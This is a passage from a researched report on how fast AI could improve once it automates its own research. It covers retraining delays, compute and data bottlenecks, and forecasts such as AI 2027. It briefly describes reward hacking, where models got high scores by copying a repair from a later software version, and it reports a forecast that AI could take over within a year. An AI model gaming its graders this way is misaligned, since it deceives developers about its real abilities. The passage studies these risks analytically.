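| 5 years | – | 512 times |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 times |

With four doublings a year, the explosion settles into exponential growth, with speed rising 16-fold a year. That is far faster than anything in the history of computing. The rate depends heavily on the minimum length of a round. One-month rounds would give 4,096-fold growth a year, and one-year rounds only twofold. A year is closer to the truth for the chip-design loop.

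Ord thinks AI progress could follow a similar path. It would start at the pace set by human researchers, then grow faster than exponentially as automation shortened the rounds. Once the rounds could get no shorter, growth would become exponential again at a much higher rate, then level off as the methods, hardware or training data reached their limits. He wants governments to consider making AI companies report their generation times.

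### What sets the length of a round

For software, the largest fixed delay is training a new model from scratch, which takes about three months. If a better algorithm halves the compute a model needs, a company can train a more capable model in the usual time or an equally capable one in half the time. Cutting a run from 13 weeks to one would use up nearly four doublings of efficiency, and the work would have to run on enough chips in parallel.

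Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates how much retraining would slow acceleration in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It starts from a rough estimate that, without retraining, software efficiency must double five times after full automation before the pace of software progress doubles. With retraining, efficiency must double six times, because one doubling goes into making training faster. Acceleration still happens but takes about 20 per cent longer. Retraining matters more in extreme scenarios, such as one where a single doubling would otherwise have been enough and two are needed instead.

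That calculation assumes companies shorten their training runs gradually as automation advances. If full automation arrived suddenly, while training still took 100 days, the delay would be much longer. In Forethought's main example, an explosion that would otherwise take five months would take 16, or ten if training runs took 30 days. An explosion in less than ten months is therefore unlikely unless training runs have already become much shorter or companies can avoid retraining.

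Repeatedly improving a model after its initial training can partly avoid the delay of training a new one. Further post-training, better tools and more efficient ways of running the model can all make it more useful within days or weeks. Eth and Davidson conclude that such workarounds could allow a runaway feedback loop. Ord is more doubtful, because although an AI system can redesign the software around it in seconds, that software accounts for only a small part of its research ability, and the gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same.

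Progress would likely come in bursts of quick improvements between slower rounds of retraining. The most important unknown about takeoff speed is probably how far the quick improvements can go before a company needs a new model. Knowing how long full training runs take would not be enough to answer this.

### How much progress fits into a year

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated the period after full automation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They assume that AI replaces each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review. The simulations then draw four uncertain quantities at random from these ranges:

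| Assumption | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room left for improvement, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in pace when parallel labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In 57 per cent of Davidson and Houlden's simulations, at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and in 18 per cent at least ten years do. These years of progress are measured at the pace of 2020 to 2024, when both software and compute were improving. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software, so software alone would have to make six years' worth of its usual progress to produce three years of overall progress. For comparison, going from GPT-2 to ChatGPT took about three years.

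They conclude that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as usual and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a new paradigm. Thirty years of progress would require software to become 10^30 times as efficient, but they think it can improve by a factor of only 10^6 to 10^16.

Most of the speed in the median case comes from the initial jump. At eight times the usual pace, a year brings eight years of software progress, or four years of overall progress, even without further acceleration. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes only about 3 per cent less time than the last, and the simulations lower r as software approaches its limits. The eightfold jump is therefore the first assumption a sceptic should check. Davidson and Houlden chose it after combining several rough methods, including a survey of five researchers whose answers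 implied a 10-fold or a 28-fold speed-up, depending on how the question was asked.

Their estimate of the room for improvement is even more speculative. They estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 computing operations and suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28, or 10,000 times as many. They guess that software could eventually close that gap and then become another 10^4 to 10^10 times more efficient than human learning.

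Adding retraining hardly changes the simulated odds, but the length of a round is still a useful check on them. Effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with the efficiency of the software, has recently grown about tenfold a year, or 1.8-fold every three months. If a year contained only four rounds, each would need a 5.6-fold gain to fit three years of progress into that year, or a 316-fold gain to fit ten. A 5.6-fold gain is conceivable, but fitting in ten years of progress would almost certainly require much shorter rounds.

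### The AI 2027 forecast and its revisions

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is the best-known detailed scenario of a takeoff. In it, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates the speed of a takeoff from how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next and how much AI would speed them up. It estimates that without AI's help, people would need 95 years to get from an AI vastly better than the best human researcher to one much better than people at everything. It expects AI to speed up research 250-fold at the start of that stretch and 2,000-fold at the end. At the first rate, 95 years of work would take about four and a half months, and at the second it would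 take 17 days. The scenario gives precise months, but very little is known about this stage. The 80 per cent range for the 95 years runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and the range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published a new model that put fully automated coding three to five years later than its previous model had. The previous model had left out diminishing returns to software research and the compute needed for experiments. The new model also predicts a slower takeoff, and focuses on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the old model, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed took about 30 per cent less time than the one before. In the new one, if only research taste improves, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than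 the one before in the median case, and the doublings get faster in only 38 per cent of simulations. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put the chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence at 30 per cent within a year and 60 per cent within three years.

The expected starting date then moved earlier again:

- **February 2026:** Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the takeoff would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.
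- **April 2026:** Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- **August 2026:** Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their timelines slightly. They also added the time needed to retrain models, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.
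- **November 2026:** Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reacted to new estimates of how much AI is already speeding up AI research. All of them now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress.

An early start and a fast takeoff are separate predictions. The forecasters moved their predicted start date by years in both directions within twelve months, but both of their major changes to the takeoff model, in December and August, made the predicted takeoff slower.

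Christiano has also changed his forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now predicts very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and wants a pause. World output is nowhere near doubling in four years, so a takeoff that soon would probably be fast by his own test. His change of view matters because he was the leading defender of a slow takeoff, though he and the AI Futures Project were responding to much of the same evidence.

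### Fast reasoning and slow learning

In *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, Vladimir Nesov argues that AI could automate its own development (recursive self-improvement, or RSI) and still take until the 2040s to become superintelligent. Today's AI systems generate text 100 to 1,000 times as fast as people, but they acquire deep new skills only when a company trains the next model, which takes weeks or months. An AI system might make a bigger initial advance than any human scientist, but important inventions build on earlier ones, and AI would not properly absorb its discoveries until the next model was trained.

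Automating the company's staff would not help much, because most of the delay comes from waiting for training runs to finish. Smaller models would train faster, but Nesov thinks they would not be capable enough to run the process. The remaining option is more compute, but he expects its growth to slow sharply from about 2032 as the chip industry runs short of manufacturing equipment and skilled workers.

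In his scenario, the slow-learning systems appear between 2028 and 2032 and make robots widely useful two or three years later. Industry takes another three to five years to convert to building robots. If robot-run industry then doubles every year, it is about a thousand times larger after ten years. By sometime between 2044 and 2050, there is enough compute to train new models a thousand times as fast, and discoveries that would have taken centuries take months.

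Nesov's argument and Forethought's simulations differ mainly over what an AI system can achieve between training runs. If it can build on written notes of its discoveries, or if repeated post-training can teach it lasting skills within days, research can advance without waiting for a new model. But if notes are a poor substitute for skills, a thousand fast AI researchers may repeatedly have to start again from what they learned in training.

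Nesov offers his dates as an upper limit, assuming no pause or other disruption. He gives even odds that takeoff happens by 2032, because someone could at any time find a way for AI to learn efficiently while it works, and the chips needed to use that discovery already exist.

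## Computing power as a limit

AI researchers have to test their ideas however fast they think, and most tests in AI research involve training a model. Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and enough chips for 1,000 test runs a week, or ten runs each. If 100,000 AI researchers shared the same chips, each would get one run about every two years.

Experiments already take up most of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into the final training of models it released. The rest went into experiments and other training that never reached a product.

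While waiting for computing power, AI researchers could design better experiments, drop weak ideas before testing them, or stop runs that were going badly. Whether a fixed stock of chips would prevent a software-driven explosion depends largely on how far extra thought can replace extra compute.

### The substitution formula and its ceilings

Economists describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity formula:

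Y = [aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is compute, L is research labour (human or AI), and Y is the research effort they produce together. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects the importance of compute. The exponent ρ (rho) determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is near 0, the scarcer input limits Y. When σ is 1, ρ is 0 and the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a). When σ is above 1, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

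Set today's compute and labour at 1, so that research effort is also 1, and let a be 0.5. If ρ is negative and labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero. What remains is a ceiling:

maximum Y = a^(1/ρ) × K

With ρ at −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's research effort. With ρ at −0.5, it is 0.5^(−2), or only 4 times. Smaller increases in labour have these effects:

| Research labour compared with today | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | ρ = −0.5 (σ = 0.67) |
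|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times the effort | 2.8 times | 2.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 10 times | 3.8 times |
| 1 million times | 1,000 times | 24 times | 4 times |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 times | 4 times |

In Jones's equation, ideas get harder to find as software improves, so progress slows down once research effort reaches a ceiling. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what lasting acceleration would require for different values of σ. If σ is above 1, r must be above 1, the familiar condition. If σ is exactly 1, r must be above 1/(1−a), which is 2 when compute and labour have equal weight. If σ is below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because progress would then accelerate even with a fixed human staff.

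Progress can still accelerate for a while below the ceiling, but the acceleration gets harder to sustain. If ρ is −0.2 and labour is a thousand times today's level, 1 per cent more labour raises research effort by only 0.2 per cent. Progress would then keep accelerating only if r were above 5.

### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the way AI companies respond to prices. Compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the two are good substitutes, companies should react by shifting their spending heavily towards compute. If each is of little use without the other, they should buy some more compute but spend a growing share of their budgets on people. For a company that minimises its costs, the formula implies:

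ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant

So σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute.

The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, for a total of 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from a business database. They calculated average pay for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018 by dividing the staff costs in financial statements by the number of employees. They filled the remaining gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They measured the price of compute by the cost of renting the chips each company was probably using in a given year, adjusted for the chips' speed.

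Nobody publishes how much compute the companies used for research, so Whitfill and Wu inferred it from estimates of the compute used to train each company's models. According to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year.

Their first specification uses the formula unchanged and gives a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. At that value, a 10 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of compute would lead a company to use about 28 per cent more compute per employee.

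In the second specification, experiments have to grow with the largest models. It replaces compute as an input with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. If a company has ten times as many chips but its training runs are also ten times larger, it can run no more of these experiments than before. The estimated σ is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more frontier-sized experiments.

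The two results differ because a unit of compute became cheaper relative to wages, while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute throughout. This suggests that compute was replacing labor if the price per unit is the relevant one, but that labor could not replace compute if the price of an experiment is.

Neither result is solid. The second specification is supposed to measure the effect of the number of frontier-sized experiments, but the fixed ratio of one third keeps that number constant in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The first specification has better data but is less stable. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers σ to 1.49, and a different way of calculating compute prices lowers it to 0.89. They describe all these checks as qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89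 is below 1 and would imply a ceiling of roughly 300 times. If the first specification were right, accounting for training compute should have left σ unchanged, but σ fell from 2.58 to about zero.

Choosing between the specifications requires knowing whether experiments of a fixed size keep showing what works in ever larger models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. That would be expensive, though AI labour could stand in for human labour. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

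With a at 0.5, doubling labour raises research effort by 47 per cent if σ is 2.58, by 41 per cent if σ is 1 and by 37 per cent if ρ is −0.5. It adds nothing if σ is zero. Managers' answers about a doubling could therefore help to rule out a σ near zero, but they could not distinguish a ceiling of four times from no ceiling. An experiment with a hundred times the AI labour would be far more informative, because research effort would rise tenfold if σ is 1 but only 3.3-fold if ρ is −0.5.

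Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Similar figures from several companies over time could replace the assumed ratio of one third.

### Smaller experiments and better ideas

Tom Davidson responded to the compute objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Sceptics had used a σ of 0.7, estimated from American manufacturing, which implies a ceiling of about six times today's pace. Estimates from the wider economy imply ceilings from about 2 to 100 times. Davidson notes that these estimates often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. He finds a ceiling below ten times implausible because abundant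 AI researchers could save compute in many ways, and he thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

The strength of his arguments depends on whether small experiments can reveal large gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that algorithms for training language models had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed recent improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain. Including others they had not tested, they estimated the total gain at small scale to be less than a hundredfold.

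Two changes whose value grows with compute make up 88 per cent of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, counting each doubling equally. One was the move from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at the low end of their experiments, 29 times at a more demanding level of performance, and an estimated 77 times at the amounts of compute in use in 2017. The other change was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data.

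Davidson's strongest argument is that research needs experiments, not compute as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs in the formula then grow with A. Research effort therefore grows in proportion to A whatever the value of σ, so the ceiling disappears and r only has to be above 1. But each experiment uses less compute, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable improvements yield less when compute is scarce. The argument therefore works well for improvements that help equally at every scale, but badly for those that help only in large runs.

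**Extrapolation from small scale.** Researchers do not need to see the full gain from an improvement in a small test if they can predict it. Gundlach and colleagues could see the transformer's advantage growing in models with fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), thousands of times smaller than the largest commercial ones. But extrapolation can also fail. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues relied partly on small models to derive a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. The rule recommended too little data for large models, and other researchers corrected it in 2022. AI systems doing research might extrapolate more carefully, but somebody would still have to check their predictions with large runs.

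**Better selection of ideas.** A company that tests only its best ideas needs fewer experiments. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. Estimates of σ from other industries leave out this effect because they count workers without measuring their skill. However, good judgement depends on feedback, and small tests give poor feedback about ideas that help only at scale. Ideas also interact. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains from separate changes, including replacing the LSTM. Multiplying those gains predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together gave 7.9-fold. Even a researcher who knew exactly how much each idea helped on its own would have to test the combination.

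Davidson also argues that if the compute objection were right, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments those chips can run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. Gundlach and colleagues suggest instead that progress stayed steady because growing compute kept raising the value of algorithms people had already discovered. If so, the record is weak evidence about a period in which compute stops growing.

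Their evidence covers only pretraining, the initial stage of training on large amounts of text, and the figures for large models are extrapolated far beyond the experiments. The changes they identified account for a 3,360-fold gain, well short of 22,000.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that these findings weaken the case for an explosion but thinks the effect is small. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 computing operations and a better one in 2026 with three times as many. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new algorithms look about 3.3 times as efficient, but at the 2025 scale they are only 2.5 times as efficient. He expects companies to make such comparisons every few months, and training runs grow little in that time.

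Even so, a correction of this size matters when r is close to the threshold. Using 2.5 instead of 3.3 lowers r by about a quarter, which would turn an r of 1.2 into 0.9. Comparing algorithms more often would shrink the correction, but the published estimates of r rely on public data spanning several years, not on companies' internal comparisons.

Davidson's arguments are a good reason not to apply figures from manufacturing to AI, but they do not show that the ceiling is high. In 2025, he gave a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year despite compute bottlenecks. He also expected a ρ of −0.2 to make little difference until AI labour exceeded the human contribution more than a thousandfold. Under the formula, however, research effort at a thousandfold is already only a third of what it would be with ρ at 0.

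### How fast algorithms are improving

Any estimate of r requires a rate of algorithmic progress, and the published rates differ widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives one that covers a wide range of abilities. A single benchmark can compare only a narrow range of models, because weak models fail every question and strong ones answer every one correctly. The paper therefore combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and places model ability and benchmark difficulty on the same scale, so that a model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark when the two are equal.

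The research organisation Epoch AI, where several of them work, combines this scale with data on training compute to separate gains due to better software from gains due to larger training runs. The result is an improvement in algorithmic efficiency of about sixfold a year. Other estimates, most of them collected by Cunningham and colleagues, range from far below that to well above it:

| What the estimate covers | Source | Efficiency gain per year | Doubling time |
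|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small scale | Gundlach and colleagues | 1.5-fold | 20 months |
| Pretraining, frontier scale | Gundlach and colleagues | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Pretraining, language models up to 2023 | Anson Ho and others, 2024 | 3-fold | 8 months |
| All stages of development | Parker Whitfill and others, 2025 | 3.5-fold | 7 months |
| Ability across many benchmarks | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 5 months |
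| All stages of development | Anson Ho, 2026 | 10-fold | 4 months |

Over five years, the lowest rate would make algorithms about 8 times as efficient and the highest 100,000 times. The estimates differ partly because some cover only pretraining, which leaves out reinforcement learning and everything else that happens later. They also differ partly because of the scale of the training runs. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports that in small training runs, better models produced only a 3.7-fold gain between 2019 and 2025, and better data produced a further 12-fold gain.

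AI companies rarely disclose how much compute they use, so outside researchers have to estimate it. They usually treat algorithmic progress as whatever improvement compute does not explain, which means an error in the compute estimate also distorts the estimate of algorithmic progress.

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, released some of the missing information in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. If outsiders have overestimated the growth in training compute, they have probably underestimated algorithmic progress.

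*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a clarification from Anthropic that the figure also covers post-training. Vladimir Nesov replied that because the figure applies to "most" models, the most capable ones may have used more.

Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because a company can keep its final training runs fairly small and use the rest of its chips to search for better algorithms. This counts against the idea that recent progress came mainly from ever larger training runs, at least at Anthropic. It also means that experiments need not grow as quickly as Whitfill and Wu assume in their second specification. But it does not support the idea that researchers could do without the experiments.

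### If the supply of chips slowed

The world's AI computing capacity has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. If that growth slowed, AI progress would slow too, even before AI took over the research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If research staff triple every year, research compute grows 3.3-fold and r is 1 (the value in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration), algorithms become about 3.1 times as efficient each year. If compute stopped growing while staff kept tripling, that rate would eventually settle at about 1.8-fold. Models would also stop gaining from larger training runs.

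After full automation, the effect of a chip shortage would depend mostly on σ. If σ were well above 1, a software-driven explosion could continue on the chips already installed, so a shortage that began after automation might come too late to prevent it. If σ were near 0 in the ordinary formula, research would advance only as fast as the chip supply grew, however many AI researchers there were. If capacity then doubled every 14 months instead of every seven, algorithms would improve about 1.8-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold, again with r at 1. In Whitfill and Wu's second specification, a freeze in capacity would slow research less than the ordinary formula implies, because training runs would stop growing too. Frontier-sized experiments would no longer need more and more computing power, and companies could run as many as before.

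Algorithms that need large amounts of compute would make a shortage worse. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute (T) multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithmic efficiency (A). If both are 10, capability is 100. Doubling A alone leaves it at 100, while doubling both raises it to 400. In that case, even a perfect automated researcher would soon gain nothing from better algorithms without more chips.

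Cunningham and colleagues doubt that research would continue that way. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university researchers with few chips already do. Nobody knows how many such algorithms exist, because the companies with the most researchers have had little reason to look for them.

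## Training data as a limit

A company with plenty of chips and good algorithms still needs training data. Models learn from a different kind of data at each stage of development, and some kinds are much easier to expand than others.

Pretraining uses text that people have written, mostly on the web. The largest datasets of 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, each about 0.8 English words. In post-training, developers add demonstrations. An expert writes out a good answer or records every step of a task, and the model learns to imitate this record, which researchers call a trajectory. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself and learns from a program's scores instead of from demonstrations.

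Chan and colleagues expect the supply of web text to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. They also expect that people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems that are better at the work than they are.

### When the public text runs out

The 2028 date comes from *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, revised 2024). They started from Google's index of about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they put the total at about 510 trillion tokens. Only 10 to 40 per cent of that is good enough to train on, but training on the same text several times makes this portion worth three to five times its size. Epoch AI's summary of the study gives an effective stock of around 300 trillion tokens, with a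 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

Training datasets had grown about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a dataset of 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would grow to about 330 trillion by 2028. Villalobos and colleagues combined this extrapolation with a second one based on training compute, in which the ideal amount of data grows with the square root of compute. Their median estimate for when the stock of training data would be used up was 2028, with an 80 per cent interval from 2026 to 2032.

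The date when the stock of training data runs out depends on how companies train their models. Many "overtrain" them, training a smaller model on more data so that it costs less to run. If they used five times the ideal number of tokens per parameter, the stock would run out in 2027.

The date is a rough estimate. The 2022 version of the study predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than books and scientific papers, and that repeating text did little harm. The date may move later again if training runs grow more slowly than the study assumes. Without overtraining, a run would need about 5 × 10^28 operations to use up the stock. By the square-root rule, a run of 10^26 operations needs only about 18 trillion tokens, and even 100-fold overtraining would raise that to 180 trillion.

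Running out of new training data would not stop progress immediately. Epoch AI estimates that companies could keep enlarging their models without adding data, with gains equivalent to those from up to 100 times more compute before the benefits levelled off.

Paying people to write more would hardly help. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing all day for a year would produce 70 trillion words, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Training on private messages and social media posts would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but it would violate people's privacy, and rival companies own the data.

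### Synthetic text and self-play

AI systems can write text far faster than people can. In 2024, OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Such synthetic text works well as training data when a program can check it. For example, an AI system can write a million mathematics problems with solutions and discard the wrong solutions, and the next model can train on the rest.

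It also works well for copying abilities from a large model into a small one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger language model's abilities using 3 per cent of its training compute. But copying mainly helps the small model catch up. For the small model to get ahead, the large one has to produce better examples than it normally would, for instance by thinking about each answer for much longer.

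Synthetic text is least useful for training when nobody can check it. Models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output produce increasingly uniform and less realistic text. Mixing human text into the training data reduces the damage.

Self-play needs no human examples. DeepMind's program AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. Its opponent improved as fast as it did, so the games never became too easy, and the rules determined who had won. Self-play is harder to apply to most jobs, because they have neither complete rules nor an undisputed winner.

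### Environments built for practice

For most other work, companies have to build environments where the model can practise. *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (Barber and Denain, 2026) draws on interviews and written answers from 18 people in this industry. An environment might be a copy of a holiday-rental website, where the task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates. A grader, usually a program or another AI model, then scores the answer.

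A model learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, because training works by comparing good attempts with bad ones. Developers therefore look for tasks that the model solves at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, and may drop them once it succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. As models improve, developers constantly need new tasks.

The main danger is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. In some programming environments, models were supposed to write a repair but found it in a later version of the same software. Making a grader robust takes many rounds of testing.

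Barber and Denain collected these typical prices:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Compute for training on one task | about $2,400 |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Accurate copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Contract with an AI company | often six or seven figures a quarter |

A bad task can therefore waste more money in compute than it cost to buy. In September 2025, *The Information* reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each, with nothing left for the environments themselves. OpenAI's research compute for 2026 was projected to cost about $19 billion, so data is still the smaller expense. But companies also use their own chips to generate data, which narrows the gap. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could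 slow the superintelligence race* reports guesses that this uses around 20 per cent of compute.

AI already helps to build environments, with mixed results. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that people use AI to throw together website copies too buggy to be useful. Managers also struggle to stop contractors from handing their tasks to a language model. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments for several leading AI developers, told Transformer that the scarce resource is experts, and that trying to do the work too quickly just produces "slop". His tasks on resisting malicious instructions need people skilled at attacking AI systems, and there are few of them.

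Better AI programmers should make the software cheaper fairly soon. Choosing worthwhile tasks and checking the graders will probably be harder to automate, because both depend on knowing how a profession works in practice.

### Learning from use

A model can also learn from the work people give it. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, can turn data from its users into training tasks. This data comes from real work, so it is harder to game than an artificial grader.

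*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that AI cannot become superintelligent without training data. The title alludes to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. On this view, a company that automated its research and trained only against its own tests would get systems that did extremely well on those tests but were not superintelligent.

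AI systems learn slowly from real-world use when mistakes are dangerous or expensive. Self-driving cars have taken decades to develop, even with practice in simulation, because developers could not let them crash repeatedly on public roads to find out what worked. Learning is also slow in the many jobs where it takes months or years to see whether a decision was right.

### Better algorithms or better data

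Data would matter less if models learned more from each example. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, far less than Waymo's cars needed. Davidson takes such comparisons as proof that much more efficient learning is possible, though the teenager has already had years of practice at seeing and moving.

Better algorithms may already let models learn more from the same data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, examined more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Cunningham and colleagues cite the paper for the view that most of this progress is "data-augmenting", meaning it has the same effect as adding data. Villalobos and colleagues think the gains might be fast enough to make up for a fixed stock of text, but they do not know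 how much of the progress comes from needing less data.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues instead, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), that few recent changes to algorithms have had a massive effect and that better data has had a much larger effect than most of them. Ho now finds this partly convincing. His own estimate of tenfold progress a year implies a million-fold gain in efficiency over the six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, yet the two designs are not very different.

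In Patel and Han's experiments, better data produced about three times as large a gain as better models did, which supports Millidge. The experiments also show why the gain may not last. Their 2019 dataset contained only about 9 billion tokens, from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, developers were using programs to select the most useful pages from the whole web. Most of the datasets in the study were selected from the same web archive, and there is a limit to how much anyone can gain by selecting from it again.

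For pretraining, Millidge has the stronger argument. Cleaner data and better algorithms both reduce the compute a model needs, so the eight-month halving time doesn't settle the question. But Patel and Han trained only very small models, which benefit most from careful data selection. A large model may do better with more text of lower quality.

Even if Millidge is right, automation could speed up this kind of progress, because an automated researcher could test new filters and measure the results. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web text probably gives a one-time gain, while post-training data may be easier to expand and automate.

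### Skills that can be tested and skills that cannot

Reinforcement learning works best where results are quick and clear. An AI researcher can change a training procedure, train a small model and see whether its score improves. A biologist may have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover, pay for every attempt and still get an ambiguous result. For example, finding out which medicines slow human ageing could take 60 years.

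The main disagreement is whether practice on checkable tasks also teaches a model to do work that is harder to check. Davidson expects that an AI system that could quickly learn law, video games and drug discovery would have learned a general way of learning, and would need only a little real-world data to confirm that it worked elsewhere. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects training to require "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories in every single field and skill". The evidence is limited: models trained on mathematics and code developed strategies that look like general reasoning, but one founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks carry over less well to other abilities.

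Cunningham and colleagues build this uncertainty into their model by splitting AI capabilities in two. Narrow capabilities (C₁) are those that improve algorithms, and broad capabilities (C₂) are those that raise economic output. Only C₁ feeds back into AI research, so the condition for accelerating algorithmic efficiency (A) does not include C₂ at all. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, the sum of three terms must be above 1:

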